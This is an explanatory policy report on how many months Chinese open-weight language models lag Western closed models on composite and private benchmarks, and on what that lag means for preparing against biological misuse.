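# How far Chinese open-weight language models trail Western closed models, and whether the delay helps against biological misuse

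## Open-weight models, closed models and what "months behind" means

A large language model uses its weights, a very large set of numbers also called parameters, to turn a user's input into text, code and other output. Training a model means adjusting the weights, at great expense, until the output is good. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run, copy and modify it. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and lets users reach the model only through servers it controls.

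In late 2026 the best closed models come from American companies, and the best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese ones. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 put the open-weight models two to ten months behind. Biosecurity specialists care about this lag because the developer of a closed model can put safeguards around a dangerous ability, but those safeguards stop mattering once anyone can download a model with the same ability.

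### What a closed developer can do

People use a closed model through a website or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests, so the developer handles every request. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, explains that the company can therefore watch for suspicious patterns of use, add filters that block dangerous requests, and stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. The company can also ban an account or patch a weakness for every user at once. It can even withdraw the model without users' consent, as OpenAI did when it took GPT-4.5 off its API in July 2025, less than five months after launch.

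A company that publishes weights gives up these powers over every released copy. It can still police a version it hosts, but users can avoid that by downloading the weights and running them elsewhere. They can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The developer can't recall the model either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

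Hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.5 terabytes of memory. That is far more than a home computer has, but anyone who can rent a cluster of servers could run it.

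"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Özcan and colleagues prefer the narrower term because the weights are what matter for misuse.

### The developers and their releases

Four Chinese developers account for most of the models that matter here. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI and also in Beijing, makes GLM. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a dated table of releases that covers many of their models up to spring 2026. The main open-weight ones since 2023 are:

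- **2023:** the first Qwen weights (August) and a larger Qwen with 72 billion parameters (December); DeepSeek Coder and DeepSeek LLM (November).
- **2024:** DeepSeek-V2 (May); Qwen2 (June); DeepSeek-V3 (26 December).
- **2025:** DeepSeek-R1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers (20 January); Qwen3 (28 April); Kimi K2 (July), with GLM-4.5 a few weeks later; Kimi K2 Thinking (6 November); DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 December).
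- **2026:** GLM-5 (11 February); Kimi K2.6 (20 April); DeepSeek-V4, in preview (24 April); Kimi K3 (July); Qwen3.8-Max (12 August); Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November).

GLM-5.3 belongs with the 2026 group too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as the top open-weight model for cyberattack skills in October.

The closed models usually used for comparison are OpenAI's GPT and o-series, Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models, far fewer than the number of open-weight providers.

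The split between open Chinese models and closed Western ones has exceptions. Meta led the open-weight field for a time with Llama, then released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon published those of a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest models closed, and it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights.

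### Defining the lag

Let C(t) be the best score that any closed model has reached by date t, on some chosen test, and let O(t) be the best score that any open-weight model has reached by the same date. Both rise in steps, on the days when somebody releases a better model, and stay flat in between. The score gap on date t is

C(t) − O(t).

The backward-looking lag is

L(t) = t − (the first date on which C reached O(t)).

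The lag is the number of days since a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model available today.

An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose closed developers release model A1 on 1 January with a score of 100, A2 on 1 April with 110, and A3 on 1 July with 120. Open-weight developers release W1 on 1 June with 109 and W2 on 1 October with 118.

| Date | What happens | Best closed | Best open-weight | Score gap | Lag |
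|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | W1 released | 110 | 109 | 1 point | 61 days |
| 30 June | nothing | 110 | 109 | 1 point | 90 days |
| 1 July | A3 released | 120 | 109 | 11 points | 91 days |
| 30 September | nothing | 120 | 109 | 11 points | 182 days |
| 1 October | W2 released | 120 | 118 | 2 points | 92 days |

On 1 July the score gap jumps from 1 point to 11. The lag grows by only one day, because it depends on when closed models first passed 109, and A3 doesn't change that date. Several strong closed releases in quick succession can therefore open a wide score gap while the backward-looking lag barely changes. Only a better open-weight model reduces the lag, which otherwise grows by a day every day.

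The reported lag therefore depends a good deal on the date of measurement. It is two months on the day W1 came out, but about four months (121.5 days) when averaged over every day from 1 June to 30 September. Both are correct, and published figures use both conventions, so comparing one kind with the other can make the lag seem to have changed when it hasn't.

Kimi K3.1 Pro went through the same cycle. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it on a composite score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind.

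The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot AI opened K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted the same day that the model was not yet open-weight. Counting from October would cut the lag at release from 64 days to 52. That date may be sensible for a business choosing a supplier, but it is the wrong one for assessing misuse, because Moonshot could still monitor and ban users during those twelve days, as any closed developer can.

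### Four choices that move the number

The backward-looking lag measures catching up that open-weight models have already done. Planners usually want the forward-looking lag, which is how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model. In symbols, that is the first date on which O reaches C(t), minus t. Nobody can measure it until the match happens. In the invented example, a person who asked on 1 April how long A2's lead would last had to wait 183 days, until 1 October, for the answer, because W1 fell one point short.

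Getting the figure sooner requires extrapolation, which is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a plot of Artificial Analysis scores to forecast that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

**Public or internal frontier.** The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. Nearly all estimates count only models that outsiders can use, but developers have their models earlier. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the lag behind o3 is almost four months longer if counted from the announcement. Some models are never released. Both Raschka and Epoch AI warn that unreleased models could make the true gap larger than their figures. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much larger, and the answer probably changes with each company's commercial plans.

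The measured lag depends on whether catching up requires a higher score or only a statistical tie. Test scores are noisy, so a one-point difference may mean nothing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, writes that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with composite scores of 94.1 and 95.5 respectively. Epoch AI also accepts ties. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126 on Epoch AI's main scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

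The effect can be large, because closed models arrive in steps and a tie can move an open-weight model up a whole step. If W1 counts as equal to A2 in the example, the lag is zero on 1 June. It starts growing only on 1 July, when A3 moves ahead, and reaches 91 days by 30 September, compared with 182 under the strict rule. The effect is similar in real data. Epoch AI's average lag for the first five months of 2026 rises from four months to six if an open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching.

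Accepting a tie allows for measurement error, but it favors the open-weight model, especially when the test is noisy. The strict rule avoids this bias but can make a trivial shortfall look like a lag of months.

**Chinese models or all open-weight models.** The lag of Chinese models and the lag of all open-weight models have been about the same for most of 2025 and 2026, because Chinese models led the open-weight field. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, well behind Kimi. The two lags differed more before 2025. In the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, so the open-weight lag briefly vanished. Epoch AI's separate comparison of American and Chinese models has never shown a gap of less than four months.

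That comparison also counts closed Chinese models. This has made little difference so far, since nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, but it will matter more if other Chinese companies keep their leading models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. China could then get closer to the American frontier while the models anyone can download fell further behind.

### Access restrictions and the biological case

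Western companies and governments restrict access to advanced AI in three ways that bear on the lag:

- **Limits on users.** A developer can hold back a model, or reserve its riskier abilities for customers it has vetted.
- **Limits on Chinese use of closed models.** OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and American developers try to stop rivals from using their models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for this purpose. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes American companies strengthening their defences against it before the release of K3.1 Pro.
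- **Limits on chip exports.** The US government restricts sales to China of the processors that developers use to train and run large models. High-Flyer reportedly bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the rules took effect.

Vetting users protects a closed model from misuse today but appears to do little to slow anyone building a competitor. Chip controls and barriers to distillation are meant to slow competitors, and if they work, they lengthen the lag.

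A longer lag would help against biological misuse by giving governments, laboratories and companies more time to put other defences in place. The concern is uplift, the improvement a model brings to a person's performance over what that person could do without it. If a closed model becomes skilled enough at biology to give real uplift to someone trying to make a weapon, its developer can filter requests, watch for warning signs and shut accounts, though these defences are imperfect. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, a malicious user can switch to it. The time between the closed model reaching that level and an open-weight model matching it is called the preparation window.

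The window is a forward-looking lag, measured at one level of one skill. Commonly cited figures are mostly backward-looking and mostly describe general ability, so they are at best a stand-in for the window. A small difference in the score at which a model becomes dangerous can also change the window's length a great deal. In the invented example, the window would have been 61 days if that score were 109 and 183 days if it were 110.

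Somebody also has to notice that the time to prepare has begun, or the lag won't help, however long it is. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that, without systematic testing before release, people might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after its weights were public and someone had misused them.

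## Composite benchmark scores since 2023

Most published estimates of the lag are based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. No single benchmark covers the whole period since 2023, because models get nearly everything on it right after a few years, usually one to three according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 came out more than three years before Kimi K3, and comparing models that far apart requires a composite, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

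Epoch AI has used its composite score, the ECI, to estimate average lags of three, four and seven months. The estimates differ because it compared different groups of models over different periods, with different rules for what counts as a tie.

### How the ECI works

According to Epoch AI, the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, but a model needs only four usable scores to be included. The index therefore depends on overlap between the tests that different models have taken. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their scores on B show how the models compare, and that comparison shows how hard A is relative to C. With enough such overlaps, the index can place a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no tests in common.

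Epoch AI borrows the mathematics from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4 but have very different slopes.

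| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Benchmark scores also convert back into capabilities. For example, 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI both correspond to a capability of 150. Epoch AI's software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This gives a range for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. Epoch AI uses release dates only after the fit, to plot the capability scores against time.

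The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gap means the same anywhere on the scale, but a single score is meaningful only in comparison with another. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write. Google DeepMind sells closed models that the index ranks, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

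Scores can change after publication because Epoch AI refits all of them when new results come in. Between Epoch AI's October 2025 and September 2026 data, Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6, while OpenAI's o3 rose half as much, from 144.2 to 147.1. This narrowed the gap between them from 9.4 points to 6.5, so early estimates for a new model deserve some caution. The index can also overrate a model whose developer trained it with well-known benchmarks in mind, and open-weight models tend to score worse on private tests.

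### How fast the frontier has moved

Converting a score gap into a time lag requires knowing how fast the top scores are rising. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the pace increases on 8 April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. The fit used only 17 record-setting models, so the date and size of this change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

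A later analysis by Epoch AI, with scores up to August 2026, separates reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 from other models. The top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Among other models, it rose by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two analyses divide the period differently but give similar recent rates, 14 to 15 points a year.

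### Epoch AI's three averages

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. Using scores up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It put the open-weight lag at four months for the first five months of 2026.

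| | Open-weight models, 2023–2025 | Chinese models, since 2023 | Open-weight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag | 3.5 months before rounding | 7 months | 4 months |
| Spread | 1.1 to 5.3 months (90% interval) | 4 to 14 months (lowest and highest) | 6 months under a strict rule |
| Average score gap | 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14) | not given | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| Counts as caught up if | the difference is not statistically significant | the scores are within one point | the open-weight model wins at least 5% of paired resamples |

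Part of the difference comes from which countries' models are counted. Llama 3.1 405B, which briefly closed the open-weight lag in 2024, is American, so it doesn't count toward the Chinese average. Epoch AI also averaged the lag in two ways, which would give somewhat different results even for the same models. For the 2025 estimate, it took a range of ECI scores and measured how long after closed models open-weight models reached each score. For the other two, it measured the lag on every day of the period.

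The rules for a tie matter at least as much. In the Chinese comparison, a model has to score within one point to count as tied. In the 2026 estimate, the allowed gap depends on how uncertain the scores are, and they were very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of spring 2026, had a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3.

Epoch AI's 2026 test is called a paired bootstrap. Epoch AI drew a random sample from its full set of benchmark scores, allowing the same score to come up more than once, and refitted the whole index on that sample. It repeated this many times, getting a slightly different ECI for every model each time. It then compared the open-weight model's ECI with that of each earlier frontier model within each repetition. If the open-weight model scored higher than a frontier model in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up with that model.

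This rule is generous to open-weight models, because one can score below a closed model in 19 out of 20 repetitions and still count as its equal. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data, while the strict rule gives a lag of six months.

The frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals 6.4 to 6.9 months of progress. That is much closer to the strict figure of six months than to the headline figure of four. The interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, which widens the range to between 5.6 and 9.4 months. Six months or a little more is the better central estimate for early 2026.

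The same check casts even more doubt on the October 2025 estimate. The frontier rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about 10 points a year. At that pace, a 7-point gap corresponds to a lag of more than eight months, compared with the published 3.5 months. The calculation is rough because the pace changed partway through and the frontier moves in jumps, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the tie rule accounts for much of why the published lag is so short.

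### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model that Epoch AI counted as level with GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. How the lag changed after that depends partly on the index. The table below shows the backward-looking lag, calculated from the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The last column gives figures from Raschka, who used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the same company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.

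| Model | Weights available | ECI | First closed model to score as high | Lag at release, ECI | Lag at release, Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 420 days | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 105 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 204 days | |
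| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days | |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 144 days | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | | | | 64 days |

The date for Kimi K3 is the day Moonshot published the weights, according to *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026). Moonshot had announced the model on 16 July.

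The lag shrank most in 2024, from 14 months with DeepSeek-V2 to three or four with DeepSeek-V3. One reason is that closed models had made little progress for a year. Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had in March 2023.

DeepSeek-R1's lag is more fairly described as about four months than as 34 days. R1 scored 139.7, between o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. The 34-day figure counts from the release of o1, the first closed model to score at least as high as R1, but R1 still scored below o1. The newest frontier model it had beaten was o1-mini, which was 130 days old. That gap is much closer to the four-month minimum in Epoch AI's Chinese comparison.

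Raschka's figure for R1 is also 130 days, which implies the same release date, 12 September 2024, but the method is different. Raschka counts from the first closed model that matched or exceeded the open-weight one, so one of OpenAI's September models must have scored at least as high as R1 on the Progress Index. On the ECI, R1 scored higher than both of them.

The lag grew again during 2025. Between January and November the best Chinese open-weight score rose by about 6 points, while the best closed-model score rose by more than 10. By the end of the year no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. In 2026 the lag at release fell somewhat, to about five months on the ECI for Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3.

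On the Progress Index the lag fell further, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing these release-day lags with Epoch AI's daily averages overstates the recent improvement. In the hundred days between the two releases, the lag could have grown from 95 days to 195, an average of 145 days, or nearly five months. The average would be lower if another open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 during that time.

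The other releases on Raschka's list make it hard to see a steady decline in the lag. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, before R1 appeared, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag on the list, but it is one model on one index, and Epoch AI's September scores predate it.

The forward-looking lag is more useful for biosecurity, and it is already known for older closed models. On the ECI, o1 led open-weight models for 220 days, until a Qwen3 model passed it in July 2025. The lead lasted 286 days for o3, until January 2026, and 251 days for Gemini 3 Pro, until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. These leads of seven to nine months are longer than most of the backward-looking lags in the table, because an open-weight release often passes several closed models at once, the oldest of which came out well before the newest.

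### When composites disagree

The same model can have very different lags on different composites. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured lags on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as of June 2026. They ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3.

The ECI almost reverses the two gaps. It puts DeepSeek-V3 about three and a half months behind and DeepSeek-V4 Pro eight and a half months behind, because GPT-5 had scored slightly higher than V4 Pro the previous August. Chance alone is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's gap, since even a score at the top of its 90% interval would have left it five months behind.

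The choice of tests is a more likely explanation. The Intelligence Index uses today's hard benchmarks for models of every date, so older models bunch together near the bottom and their order is unreliable. That probably explains why DeepSeek-V3 is level with Claude 3 Opus on this index but was more than 6 points ahead on the ECI. For recent models, the two indexes give more weight to different skills, and V4 Pro may be better at those that count for more on the Intelligence Index.

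A developer's own choice of benchmarks can flatter its model even more. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On the ECI, however, Sol is nearly 4 points ahead of Kimi K3. Moonshot's benchmarks alone would suggest almost no lag, because Kimi K3 won most of them against a model that OpenAI had released only a week before Moonshot's announcement.

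Composite scores also average over skills that reach open-weight models at different speeds. On a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for cyberattack skills at six to seven months in October. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model evaluator, has its own aggregate score.

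### SemiAnalysis and the claim that the lag keeps halving

SemiAnalysis argues that every benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day, and that it eventually stops being informative as developers work to improve their scores. It therefore rejects a single continuous scale and divides the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks. Within an era, the best result on each benchmark counts as 100, the other models score in proportion, and the composite is the plain average of a model's scores.

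On this measure Llama-2-70B began the first era 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 39.9 to its 75.7. DeepSeek-R1 began the second only 12.1 points behind o1. SemiAnalysis then measured how long open-weight models took to catch the closed model that opened each era:

- **Early scaling:** Llama 3.1 405B caught GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's launch.
- **Reasoning:** an updated DeepSeek-R1 closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
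- **Agents:** Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

SemiAnalysis concludes that the closing time halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence for that pattern. The size of the last drop also depends on which closed model is chosen. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to half, but a drop from 8.5 to 6 is less than a third.

The starting date is a more serious weakness. SemiAnalysis starts the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, because developers found it so reliable in practice. But GPT-5 had already reached the same level on the ECI on 7 August. Counting from that date, Kimi K2.6 took about eight months to match it, which is hardly faster than in the reasoning era. The lag seems to have shrunk since 2023 on every index, but the evidence that it halved again after early 2025 is weak.

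The score gaps don't show a trend either. Each era uses different tests and sets a different model's score to 100, so a 12.1-point gap in one era can't be compared directly with a 35.8-point gap in another.

SemiAnalysis argues convincingly that longer safety testing of closed models can't explain why open-weight models seem to be catching up faster. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, while SemiAnalysis estimates the wait for Claude Fable 5 at about 114 days.

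Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, which would put the lag at zero, but SemiAnalysis acknowledges that its own staff still prefer Fable for daily work. It attributes this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training models to do well on public benchmarks.

### Why a percentage gap is not a lag

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports the gap between leading American and Chinese models as a percentage. A percentage gap can show which model is ahead on a test, but not by how many months.

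The table of WeirdML and ARC-AGI scores shows that the same lag can correspond to a gap more than twice as large on one benchmark as on the other. At the current pace, the frontier takes about four months to gain 5 ECI points. Two models with ECI scores of 145 and 150 differ by 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 points on ARC-AGI.

The gap on a single benchmark also shrinks as models approach full marks. According to the ECI formula, two models 8 ECI points apart, on either side of ARC-AGI's difficulty, should score about 30% and 70%. Models at 157 and 165, also 8 points apart, should score about 92% and 98%. The benchmark gap would fall from 40 percentage points to 6 because the test had become too easy, while the weaker developer remained 8 ECI points behind. Someone following only that benchmark might wrongly conclude that the developer had nearly caught up.

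Composites don't solve this problem if the reader turns their scores into percentages. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. That gap of 31 points, or 8%, corresponded to a lag of 93 days. On the Intelligence Index, the same model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A percentage would be meaningless on the ECI, because Epoch AI could add 100 to every score without changing anything about the models.

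Outscoring one company's model is also a poor guide to the lag, which depends on the best closed models. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index when it launched in October, but Kimi still trailed the best closed models.

### What a month of lag contains

Measuring the lag in months also has a weakness, because the amount of progress in a month changes. A four-month lag equals 2 ECI points at 6 points a year, the pace of the older kind of model, and 4.7 ECI points at 14 points a year.

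Epoch AI offers a rough way to convert ECI points into task length. When it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon, the research group METR's measure of the longest software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. On that conversion, a model four months ahead could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rival could at the old pace, and almost twice as long at the new pace. These multiples are only illustrative, because the relation may not have held since the launch.

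When progress is faster, a shorter lag can leave the same gap in scores. A lag of 14 months at 6 points a year and a lag of six months at 14 points a year both come to 7 points. The gaps Epoch AI measured are consistent with this, at 7 points on average from 2023 to 2025 and 8 in early 2026. Open-weight models now reach a given level much sooner after closed models than they did in 2024, which leaves less time to prepare for their release, but the best closed models are still about as far ahead in ability.

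## Tests whose questions are kept private

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, and often its answers. These can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer who wants a better score can train on problems that closely resemble them. Held-out tests reduce both risks by keeping their questions private. In the largest comparison of the two kinds of test, open-weight models trailed closed models by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

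*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late May, compares how far open models trail closed ones on 8 private and 9 public benchmarks, using about 110 data points. The private tests include FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), METR's time horizons, and WeirdML, which Ihle runs. The public ones include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks).

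### Timing each threshold

On each benchmark, the study sets a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed thresholds on various benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025. Each of those crossings gives a lag of 4.3 months, which the study plots at the open-weight model's date, January 2025. If the same two models produce a lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the study counts only one.

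This measure usually gives a longer lag than the backward-looking one defined earlier. In the invented example from the first section, W2 scores 118 on 1 October. Suppose the thresholds are 110, which A2 was the first to reach on 1 April, and 115, which A3 was the first to reach on 1 July. The study would record lags of 183 and 92 days for W2, an average of about 138. The backward-looking lag on that day is only 92 days, because it leaves out the longer wait since A2 reached 110.

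The difference puzzled one reader, who asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2. Ihle and colleagues replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that was about ten months old. Their figures of eight to ten months are therefore most comparable to the seven to nine months for which o1, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro stayed ahead on the ECI. Comparing them with the ECI's headline average of four months exaggerates the disagreement.

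Today's figure counts only leads that open-weight models have already closed. This keeps it comparable with earlier figures, but it leaves out any current lead, however long it has lasted.

### How the lag has moved on private tests

The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and then grew on both the public and the private benchmarks until the study ended in May 2026. The two sets share no tests, so one faulty benchmark can't explain the trend. When Ihle and colleagues counted only Chinese open-weight models, the results were nearly the same from July 2024 onward, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese lag was notably longer.

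WeirdML results had already suggested the same thing in 2025. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek-R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up with OpenAI's o1 on this kind of task. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched the advance it brought.

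The newer study predates Kimi K3, so it can't show whether the lag kept growing after May 2026. It also has few data points for any one period. The trend since early 2025 is better supported than the exact length of the lag in months.

### Tuning to public benchmarks

Ihle and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models fail to remove some benchmark questions from their training data, train their models to do well on the tests, or both. This would raise scores on public tests more than on private ones, making the lag measured on public tests look shorter than it is.

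*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmark scores than their American competitors do, because a reputation for keeping up with the frontier helps them raise money and attract users. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), leading American companies pay huge sums for new training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking, and companies that follow them, often Chinese, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. If a supplier can build an environment that mirrors a well-known benchmark, Lambert expects Chinese developers to keep up on that benchmark.

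The 35 benchmarks that made Kimi K3 look good in Moonshot's own results also covered a narrow range of skills. According to scaling01, 24 of them tested vision or agentic work. None tested long documents, cyberattack skills, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious mathematics test.

A model that has memorised particular questions during tuning will fail on new ones, but a model tuned on a type of problem will do better on every problem of that type, including the private ones.

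ARC-AGI-2 offers a rough check for memorised questions because it has a public set and a "semi-private" one, which outsiders can't download. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's result on each of the 120 public tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, Kimi K3 solved about 55% of them and scored 60.4% on the semi-private set. If it had memorised the public answers, it should have scored higher on the public set. The check covers one model on one benchmark, and it doesn't rule out heavy training on similar puzzles.

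### Other explanations for the longer private lag

A tester who sends private questions to a Chinese developer's own servers risks leaking them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR needs an outside host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data. Outside hosts sometimes run open-weight models with bugs that are hard to detect, which would lower scores mainly on private tests.

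Epoch AI describes one case, in which the host made testing harder without lowering the score. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through the American host Fireworks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model did as well on public benchmarks there as on DeepSeek's own service. But so many requests failed that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems and retried each until it went through. Using a sample made the score less precise.

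Closed models have also had technical failures during testing. Epoch AI marked 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 FrontierMath answers as wrong because the requests kept failing. Network errors and timeouts disrupted Grok 4's attempts at 8 of the 48 hardest problems. A developer's own service can be unreliable too. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen3.5 to benchmarks, but adds that errors in Alibaba's own API may have caused some of the model's odd behaviour. Poor hosting probably lengthens the lag measured on private tests somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much across many models.

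Test scores include some luck, so the first model to cross a threshold is likely to have been lucky. If a group of models are equally able and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.7 points too high. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models tend to cross thresholds too early and the lag looks too long. Public benchmarks have the same bias, so it explains the difference between the two figures only if private testers run an even smaller share of the open-weight models.

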